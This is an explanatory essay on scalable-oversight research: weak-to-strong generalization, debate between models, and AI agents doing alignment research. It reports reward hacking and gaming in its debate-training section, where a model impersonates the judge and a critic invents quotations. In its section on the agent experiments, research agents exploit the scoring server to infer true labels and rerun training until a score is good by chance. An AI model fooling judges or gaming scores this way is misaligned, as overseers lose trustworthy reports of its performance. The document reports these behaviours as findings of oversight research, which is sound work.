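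The proof works only if the student can express the truth, as the one here can by answering 5. A student that is bad at the task will also misfit its labels, but without improving on them. The student's possible answers must also form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also possible. This is true when fine-tuning adjusts only the last layer of a model, but usually not when it adjusts the whole model, as in OpenAI's main experiments. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification and partly relaxed the convexity requirement by combining several strong models.

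*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains why a capable student can't copy some of its supervisor's mistakes. In its example, the supervisor is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse. A student that only counts words can learn this rule exactly, including its mistakes. A student built on a pretrained language model tends to treat reviews with similar meanings alike. If the rule mislabels one review but gets its close paraphrases right, this student can't copy the mistake without also getting the paraphrases wrong.

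The effect depends on how many of the mislabelled reviews have correctly labelled neighbours, which Lang and colleagues estimated from data. For negative reviews, their theory predicted that the student would correct some mistakes, and its error rate was 4%, compared with 11% for the rule. For positive reviews, the theory gave no such guarantee, and the student's error rate was slightly higher than the rule's, at 35% compared with 33%. These are the worst results from five runs on one small task, but it's encouraging that the theory distinguished the two cases.

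Both explanations imply that too much training is harmful. Training aims to reduce the student's disagreement with its supervisor, but Yao and colleagues proved that reducing it also shrinks the student's possible gain. Burns and colleagues had already found that when the gap between student and supervisor was large, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned their supervisors' mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR on the language datasets by about 15 points, but finding that moment requires true labels, which nobody would have for a superhuman model.

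These theories assume that the student already has the relevant knowledge. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, model how training brings it out. In their mathematical setting, pretraining has narrowed down where the relevant feature lies without identifying it, and the student can then find it from the supervisor's labels without losing its other abilities. Their networks have two layers and their data is synthetic, so the proof shows that this mechanism is possible but doesn't show that GPT-4 worked this way.

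The effect should therefore appear when the student already has a good grasp of the task from pretraining and has difficulty imitating the supervisor's mistakes. Both conditions depend on how the student compares with its supervisor, so they don't require a frontier model. A modest student can meet them if its supervisor is weak enough.

### Two ways superhuman models may differ

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiment and the real problem, and both could make their results too optimistic.

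The first is that a superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting people, because so much of its training data comes from them. It might then learn to say what a human labeller would say, mistakes included. The students in the experiments were poor at imitating small models, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. The researchers then made imitation easy by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss. This is an extreme test, since no real model will find the labeller's opinion written in the question, but it shows that nearly all of the effect can disappear when the supervisor's errors are easy to copy.

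The second difference is that GPT-4's pretraining data contained many examples of people answering questions like those in the tests. A superhuman model's best abilities may never appear in its data, and could be harder to bring out. The image experiment partly addresses this concern, because the students had learned from photographs without labels and still recovered about half of the gap. But those students were not superhuman, and sorting photographs into familiar categories is very different from judging a million lines of code.

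Better methods also won't remove the practical problem of checking whether generalization succeeded. Calculating performance gap recovered (PGR) requires a ceiling, which is the strong model's performance when trained on true labels. EleutherAI points out that even if a superhuman model happened to generalize as its developers hoped, they would need a source of truth more reliable than ordinary human supervision to confirm it.

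### Why December 2023

Most of the ideas were old. In 2004, Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio proposed training models to be confident on unlabeled examples. In 2014, Scott Reed and colleagues handled noisy labels (labels that are sometimes wrong) by blending them with the model's own predictions, much as the confidence loss does. Other researchers had trained student models that outperformed their teachers, but Burns and colleagues note that in two prominent examples the students also learned from true labels. Researchers studying noisy labels had often assumed random mistakes, which are easier to overcome than a weak model's consistent ones.

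The alignment side of the idea was more recent. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, an experiment on a model whose ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less expert group tries to get good work out of the model, and the more expert group checks the results. In a 2022 post, Samuel Bowman asked when researchers could run such tests without people, which is close to what OpenAI did. At about the same time, Christiano and colleagues described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows instead of what a human would believe. Burns and colleagues see their setup as a way to study such problems by experiment.

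If the idea dates from 2021 or 2022, the lag was one to three years. Better models don't explain the delay in finding the basic effect, since the image models were all available by 2021. Cheaper compute probably doesn't either. The researchers don't report what their experiments cost, but the quickest ones left the large models unchanged, and EleutherAI ran its experiments with far less compute than OpenAI had.

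People are a better explanation. The paper was the first from OpenAI's Superalignment team, formed earlier that year. Collin Burns, a lead author, had already worked with university researchers on finding what language models know without using labels. Researchers who trained models on crude rules had long seen the models outperform those rules, but they wanted cheap labels. Unlike the Superalignment team, they had no reason to treat a weak supervisor as a stand-in for humanity.

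The model mattered as much as the team for the paper's best-known result, which was recovering nearly 80% of the gap between a GPT-2-level model and GPT-4. This required GPT-4 to exist, and only people inside OpenAI could fine-tune the whole family of models. The team formed months after the model, so by the rule that the last factor to arrive is the limiting one, the team was the limiting factor here too. GPT-4 may also have contributed to the team's creation. Burns and colleagues write that AI had advanced faster than almost anyone expected, and give this as a reason to take superhuman models seriously.

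Other researchers could take up the experiment quickly because it needs no human labellers and produces a single score. OpenAI released its code and offered $10 million in grants for work on aligning superhuman AI. Much of the later research has used small open models. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), for example, the weak model writes criticism instead of labels, and a critic with 1.7 billion parameters improves a student with 4 billion. The experiment suits AI agents for the same reasons. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes setting nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on raising PGR.

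## Debate between models, from proposal to experiment

Researchers who work on debate try to get better labels instead of making do with poor ones. Two models argue opposite sides of a question before a less capable judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

It took eight years to get from the proposal to good evidence that training with debate helps a capable language model. Researchers spent much of that time waiting for models that could argue well. But debates between people also failed at first, and a better model wouldn't have fixed that.

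### The game

Both models see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a person reads the exchange and picks the winner. The same model usually plays both sides, so neither side is stronger. After training, the developers need only the opening answer, because the debates have already removed the incentive to lie.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. The judge likes Bali because it's warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge sees only the objections that each debater thinks are most damaging, not a full list of each place's merits.

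Debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that's true, the best way to win is to be honest. They didn't claim to have shown this, and they listed several ways it could fail. Judges might stick to what they already believe or be unable to follow the argument. Training might also cycle between honesty and lying. Once both debaters became honest, they could forget how to catch lies, and one that started lying again would then win.

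### How a short debate can settle a long question

Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge can answer some questions alone. For others, the judge can't find the answer but can check one, as with a completed sudoku. Debate between perfect players goes much further and can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which covers everything a computer could work out with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation took.

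Counting prime numbers shows how. Suppose Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are really eight.

1. Bob asks her to split the total. She says five from 1 to 10 and four from 11 to 20. Bob knows that there are only four up to 10, so he challenges the five.
2. She splits the five into three from 1 to 5 and two from 6 to 10. Bob challenges the two.
3. She splits the two into one from 6 to 8 and one from 9 to 10. Bob challenges the last of these.
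4. She has to name the prime, and says 9. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Bob wins.

However Alice splits a false total, at least one part must be false. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the primes up to a billion would take about 30 rounds. The judge does some addition and checks one number.

The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which part is false. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and didn't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) further objects that a judge who can certify right answers doesn't yet have a model that produces them, so a theory of debate should also explain how a model learns from it.

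### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

In 2018 language models were too weak to debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise a digit from four or six of its pixels, chosen at random. Two debaters who could see the whole image each named a digit, one true and one false, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest debater got credit for an image only if it could win against all nine false digits.

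| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, with random pixels | With debate, liar names a digit first | With debate, liar can change its story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The honest debater had a large advantage in this game, especially when the liar had to commit to one lie. But the liar could only reveal real pixels, whereas a debater using sentences can make false or misleading claims. The debaters were also search programs rather than trained models, and they chose each pixel by trying 10,000 continuations of the game against the judge. Search programs and digit classifiers both existed well before 2018, so the idea was the limiting factor for this experiment.

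### Debates between people, 2019 and 2020

In the second half of 2019, OpenAI tested debate using people in place of models that didn't exist yet, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup*. The team took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. An honest debater defended the right answer against a dishonest debater defending a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

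The early debates didn't work reliably, even when very able judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. So the team made the debaters pick one disputed claim at a time and argue about it. The last and narrowest claim decided the result.

The new rules exposed a problem with ambiguous words. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the total displaced by ice and air together doesn't rise, so nothing overflows. If "the iceberg" includes the air, its displacement doesn't change. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on which step the honest debater attacked, and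 the honest debater had too little space to explain the trick.

The team responded with cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. That copy has no information about which step is now in dispute, so it can't adapt its definition. Models are easy to copy, but people can only imitate this, for example by going back and replaying the debate. In theory, cross-examination also lets debate settle a larger class of problems than PSPACE.

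### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano then described a problem they could not fix. A dishonest debater can often make an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. The question is whether it has any prime factors besides itself. The honest debater uses a standard test that shows it must have some, without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a large number X and makes two claims:

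1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X.

At least one claim is false. But a debater who could reliably tell which one, for any X, could factor RSA-2048, which would take far too much computation. So the honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater says the same about the honest proof, and the judge has trouble telling the two complaints apart.

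Checking a few steps doesn't help much. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding the error, and otherwise accepts the argument as if it were sound.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that the RSA example would fool a judge for long, since the judge could learn that factoring is hard. They worried more about physics, where they built obfuscated arguments for every question they studied. To make such an argument, the dishonest debater keeps adding claims that sound relevant, each with about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After ten such claims, the debater has about five false ones to build on, and doesn't need to know which ones they are.

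This undermines the hope behind the PSPACE result. Real debaters have limited computing power, so Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only claims that the debaters have the resources to verify. Experts are often right for reasons they can't lay out in steps that a layperson could check. An AI that relied on learned intuition would have the same difficulty.

### Questions about stories

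Researchers at New York University and their collaborators moved the experiments to reading comprehension. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they paid writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer to questions about short stories. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds with the story. They were more accurate when they saw quotations the writers had picked out, but adding the arguments didn't help.

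The debaters in that experiment did not respond to each other's arguments, so a debater's lies went unanswered. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the group added counter-arguments, kept the better half of its judges and gave them five minutes. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with quotations alone and 72.2% after reading both rounds of argument, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

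*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a positive result with human debaters. Most of the 19 participants belonged to a university debate team. The judge could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. The judge could also ask questions and decided when to stop. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, since the consultancies started four months after the debates.

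The researchers also had GPT-4 debate in front of human judges, and found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggested that GPT-4 wasn't yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving, or that their prompts hadn't brought out its abilities. Skill did seem to matter in human debates, because in 46% of the judges' mistakes, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

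Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had more success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again hiding the story from the judge. Later that year, a team led by Zachary Kenton tested weak models as judges of stronger ones in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. On the mathematics, programming and logic tasks, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did little or no better than consultancy.

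| Experiment | Debaters | Judge's access to the material | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People | Whole story for 90 seconds | Quotations alone | Negative |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | Whole story for up to five minutes | Quotations alone | Negative: 72.2% against 74.8% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Quotations only | Consultancy | Positive: 84% against 74% |
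| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotations only | Consultancy | No difference |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | Quotations only | Consultancy | Positive |
| Kenton's team, 2024, maths, code and logic | Models | Everything | Consultancy | Weak or no gain |

The experiments with positive results compared debate with consultancy, in which an expert tries to mislead the judge half the time. That is easier to beat than the 2022 baseline, in which judges read helpful quotations without any arguments. Because judges in the positive experiments couldn't see the story, debaters could also help them simply by quoting the decisive sentence. That makes debate a good way to find evidence, but an AI developer also needs judges to get better at checking an argument when they can already see all the evidence.

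### When the judge can see everything

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this harder case. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. The same model, acting as a critic, could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison, the strong model defended its solution without a critic, which is fairer than making it argue for answers it would label wrong.

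They scored judges on a scale of 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 |
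| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 |

When the critic helped, it mostly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In programming, for instance, it could supply an input that made the code fail. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just noting them. The gap in problem-solving ability was a poor predictor of whether the critic helped. Qwen3.5-35B beat its judge by 13 percentage points at solving the programming problems, but its criticism was useless, while Qwen3.5-122B beat its judge by fewer than nine points and its criticism helped a great deal. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is tentative because it rests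 on only five pairs of models.

### Christiano's estimate

Christiano had expected models to be ready much sooner. In his exchange with Habryka about RLHF, he wrote that he had thought debate and task decomposition would start to work in interesting ways with models the size of curie, and that he "was off by about 2 orders of magnitude". Curie was one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and outsiders usually put it at about 6.7 billion parameters. A hundred times that is 670 billion, nearly four times the size of the full GPT-3. If he meant training compute instead, the result is also about four times that of GPT-3, assuming curie and GPT-3 were trained on the same amount of text.

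The remark deserves some weight because he was admitting a mistake about his own research. He also made it before Michael and colleagues published their results with GPT-4, which outsiders generally believe used far more than four times GPT-3's compute. GPT-4's failure as a debater suggests that even his corrected figure was too low for that task, unless better prompts would have made it succeed. But Khan's positive result the next year suggests that he wasn't far wrong.

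Size has since become a poor measure of how useful a model is as a critic. Qwen3.5-122B and gpt-oss-120B have almost the same number of parameters, but only one was a useful critic. Both are well under 670 billion, so better training has made up for some of the size Christiano thought necessary. He was right that the models of 2020 were too weak, and OpenAI's 2022 finding that larger models write more helpful critiques is consistent with this.

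But weak models can't explain why debates between people failed in 2019 and 2022, because those debaters argued far better than curie could have. The positive 2023 result with human debaters needed skilled debaters, a suitable comparison and a judge with little information. Researchers could have arranged all of these in 2018, without a new model.

### Progress in theory

In the original theory of debate, an honest debater might need unlimited computing power to win. Theorists worked on this problem without waiting for new models. In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate, whose rules let the honest debater win with a feasible amount of computing power, even against a dishonest opponent with exponentially more.

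This helps only if the honest debater can write out its reasoning in steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why that may be impossible. An AI might reach an answer through a short calculation that only another AI can follow, while a version that people could follow would be too long to produce. The debaters then have to break the question into ever smaller parts and explore only one path, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

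Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, is meant to handle arguments whose false step is hard to find. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability instead of having to find the false one. The prover then has to pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low.

In the RSA example, the estimator could give each of the two claims a 50% chance of being true. The conclusion needs both claims to be true, so on these estimates it has at most a 50% chance, and the prover has to show that at least one estimate is too low. A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't reliably do that, though the same ignorance helped the dishonest debater under the old rules.

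The guarantee holds only for stable arguments, roughly those whose conclusions don't change when the estimates are slightly wrong. Many honest arguments may not be stable. One reader admired the proof but thought it gave little reason to worry less about obfuscated arguments in practice.

Irving helped write the 2018 proposal and both of these theories, so at least one person who understood the problem worked on it throughout. Progress on the theory required a new idea, which did not come from any experiment with a language model.

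### Training models to debate

Most of these experiments used debate to help a judge evaluate answers. The original proposal was to train models on the judge's verdicts, which is harder because training rewards any trick that fools the judge. Radhakrishnan (2023) and Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on questions about stories. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported that training the debaters made judges more accurate.

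The strongest evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026). Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task any better. The researchers trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure progress, because they wanted to imitate tasks where nobody knows the answer.

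1. The model, playing Alice, writes a solution.
2. The same model, playing Bob, writes a critique of at most 50 to 150 words, depending on the experiment.
3. The judge decides eight times whether Alice's final answer is correct. If it says yes six times, Alice's reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.
4. Training adjusts the model to do better in both roles.

In the comparison without Bob, Alice soon learned to cheat by writing comments as if they came from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, she was impersonating the judge or a critic in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge kept about the same reliability for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held up.

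The highest accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Measured as a performance gap recovered, with the model trained without debate as the starting point, that is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

The gain of two percentage points is small. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy held up as training continued, because a developer who has no correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop.

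Bob also tried to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because their length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will usually produce this behavior unless developers restrict the players. But the word limit also stops Bob from fully explaining a subtle mistake. In a separate experiment, they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, whether or not Alice was right, and he learned very slowly.

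When they weakened the judge by not letting it reason before answering, Bob invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting Alice reply to the critique restored her accuracy almost to its level with one critique and the normal judge. So extra rounds can help in training, although Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from them when judging finished answers.

Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. Wells and colleagues also trained models to debate mathematics. Accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model Wells's team used could already solve most of the problems, so the team had to weaken it by limiting how long it could reason. Gould and colleagues imitated training by generating several speeches and keeping the best. Adding a critic helped, but improving the critic this way made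 little difference.

These are all research experiments. None is evidence that a developer has used debate to train a released model, though a developer might not disclose doing so.

### Better models or better rules

Progress on debate between language models was limited by the models' abilities. Irving and colleagues proposed the game in 2018 but tested it on images of digits because no language model could play it. Using GPT-4 as a debater made no difference in 2023, and models first clearly helped weak judges who could see the evidence in 2025 and 2026. The lag between the proposal and the first convincing demonstration was about six years if Khan's result with stories hidden from the judges counts, and about eight if the demonstration has to be a training run like DeepMind's.

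The role of compute is harder to judge, because Kenton and colleagues don't report what their experiment cost. They say debate takes more training steps than the simpler method, but a large laboratory that could afford to train the model could presumably afford the extra steps too.

Debate needed well-designed rules as well as better models. DeepMind's game didn't work with a capable critic until the researchers limited the critic's words, much as OpenAI's clever human debaters had exploited loose rules in 2019. Researchers could find and fix many of these design problems in trials with people. A developer who had skipped those trials would probably have met evasion and ambiguity later, in models that argue faster than anyone can read.

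Obfuscated arguments remain a conceptual problem. The 2026 experiments hardly test for them, because a critic can read an entire program or solution to a competition problem and look for the mistake. Obfuscated arguments would matter more in a long research plan or a safety argument with thousands of steps. A more capable honest debater would find more of the flaws in such an argument, but an equally capable opponent could make the argument longer and hide its flaws better.

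## AI agents as alignment researchers: two experiments of 2026

In the cases so far, people had the ideas and experimented on models. In two experiments in 2026, Anthropic had AI agents devise and test the methods, and compared their results with those of human researchers. The agents scored higher both times, although people had chosen the problems and built the tests.

### Nine agents and one score

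In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the weak-to-strong problem (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student was one with 4 billion. The student had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. On this kind of task, OpenAI's student models had almost never recovered more than 20% of the performance gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23.

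Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel. Each had its own workspace and access to a forum for sharing findings, shared code, and a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. After five more days, or 800 agent-hours, they reached a PGR of 0.97, almost as good as training on the true labels. This cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

The comparison was uneven. The agents started with the researchers' code for the published methods and could also invent new ones. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they worked a combined 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total.

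### Correcting the teacher's labels

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the weak teacher's labels as evidence instead of as the truth:

1. Ask the strong model which reply is better before training it, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. This gives a starting probability for each reply.
2. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples. Nobody gives the program the true labels, so it picks the error rates that best explain the teacher's labels, given the strong model's opinions.
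3. Combine the starting probability with the teacher's label to get a corrected label.
4. Train the strong model on the corrected labels, then use its improved opinions to correct them again.

Suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. On examples like this, the teacher picks B 70% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is. The chance that A is better is then

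0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.70

so the corrected label still favours A. If the teacher were more reliable, picking B 90% of the time when B is better and 10% when A is, the result would be 0.31 and the label would favour B.

Some methods were much simpler. One trained the student for two passes over the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then for three passes over all of them in smaller steps. It reached a PGR of 0.68, nearly three times the researchers' best.

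### Other tasks and a larger model

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on judging whether mathematics solutions and code were correct, both new tasks, and adjusted only the methods' settings. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in code, about double the human baseline for code. The other method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but worsened performance in code. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

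The researchers also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The gain was half a point, which could easily have been noise. They think the model's initial preferences between replies were too weak. In the example above, if the strong model had given A a 50% chance instead of 80%, the corrected label would have been 0.36, and the method would mostly have repeated the teacher's label. Letting the model reason before it chose might have helped, but they didn't try it.

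Anthropic's summary says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but the technical report says it used the one that scored 0.78. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also says that the results "vanished in production", which is too strong a claim to base on one trial of a method that probably wasn't the best. Still, there is no evidence yet that the April methods improve a production model.

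The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, and so didn't need the teacher. In code, they ran the programs to check whether they worked. They also used the scoring server to work out some of the true labels, and repeated training runs until one scored well by chance. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it disqualified the entries it caught, but the agents could submit as often as they liked, so even a 0.97 earned without these tricks is the best of many attempts at the same test. The results on new tasks are better evidence that the methods work.

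### Ten alignment failures

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents a wider set of problems. The agents had to make small open models less prone to ten kinds of misbehaviour, working on one at a time. These included deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

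Four agents first surveyed the published methods for a failure. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then repeated these steps for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent reads the survey and its colleagues' results, picks a method, and describes it in a short paper before seeing how well it works.
2. A monitoring model checks the code. The method may not use test data or learn from a stronger model's answers.
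3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posts the result.

For each benchmark, the program calculates the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closes. The method's overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, its overall score is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 33%. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

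The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods mostly still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and in Petri, an automated audit in which one model generates situations that tempt another to misbehave.

Anthropic also says that the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities, but the evidence for this is weaker. The appendix to an earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed the capability check because it detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

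In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In 60 hours, it closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. But the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also choosing data to raise its score on this audit, whereas Anthropic's full training has to cover much more than ten failures.

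### The researchers' 30 ideas

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people to propose methods, with up to eight hours per idea. The participants had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented and scored the 30 ideas they submitted, which covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

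On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average. The researchers never saw their ideas run, so they couldn't fix a bad setting or a benchmark that had failed to improve. A single benchmark that fails to improve brings the whole score to zero, so some of the low scores might have been easy to fix. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison of people and agents.

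They also point out that the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all the methods were equally good and noise typically moved a score by three points, the best of 150 would look about eight points better than it really was. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would look only three points better. Noise of that size could explain a small lead but not a large one.

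The most widely repeated figures exaggerate the agents' lead over people. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for people. Anthropic published both numbers, but the 85% averages the agents' best methods over several runs, while the 20% averages six researchers' ideas. Anthropic says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human idea, so the best human idea must have closed well over half the gap.

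### What the agents cost

An agent in the August experiment cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for a human researcher to spend eight hours on one idea. The agents' figure excludes the cost of the GPUs used for training and testing.

The April figure of about $22 per agent-hour includes computing, and it makes the agents look less cheap. At $150 an hour, the two researchers' 112 hours would have cost $16,800, close to the agents' $18,000, but the agents got a far better result. Neither comparison includes the time people spent building the tests.

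Cheap labour is most useful when a computer can check the results. The server could score every proposal, whereas nobody could have read 800 hours of proposals closely enough to pick the best.

### Did human direction help?

In April, the researchers gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight given to some examples. These agents improved faster and finished with higher scores than nine agents without assigned directions, which soon settled on a few similar ideas. The undirected agents still reached almost three times the human baseline.

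In August, 30 runs that each started from a human idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose for themselves. Chen and colleagues also tested teams of five agents on the problem of jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise). In seven teams each agent got a different human idea, in another seven all five agents shared one human idea, and the last seven teams got none. The teams without human ideas finished highest, but there was no clear difference between the three groups. The teams with five ideas explored more widely at first, but that advantage was gone after about 20 methods.

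The two findings may be compatible. A vague direction leaves an agent free to find its own method, whereas a complete proposal commits it to one from the start. Wen and colleagues similarly found in April that agents did much worse when given a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. The problems also differed. Published methods for reducing sycophancy or jailbreaks work fairly well, so little is lost if every agent converges on them. The published weak-to-strong methods had reached only 0.23, so there was more to gain from searching elsewhere.

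The April result is also less certain, because it compares one team of nine with another. When Chen and colleagues repeated runs under the same conditions, the scores varied by more than the differences between versions of their setup. So the advantage of diverse directions in April might be partly luck.

Neither experiment shows that agents can do without human ideas. All the August teams could read a survey of papers written mostly by people. Agents with neither a survey nor internet access scored nearly nine points lower than agents with only a survey, though that comparison is based on single runs.

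### New methods from old parts

Most of the August methods came from the literature. On sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. On power seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly direct preference optimization. The agents then spent their time refining these methods.

In a further test on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues measured how much the choice of parts mattered by restricting what the agents could use and recording the best score found.

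| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with any permitted data | 4.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with unmodified public data | 6.0% |
| The same, with any permitted data, plus training the model to match a copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Anything the main rules allowed | 26.4% |

The best method in the last row steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy by changing its internal activity, then trained the model to match that copy. Both techniques were already known, and much of the gain came from combining them.

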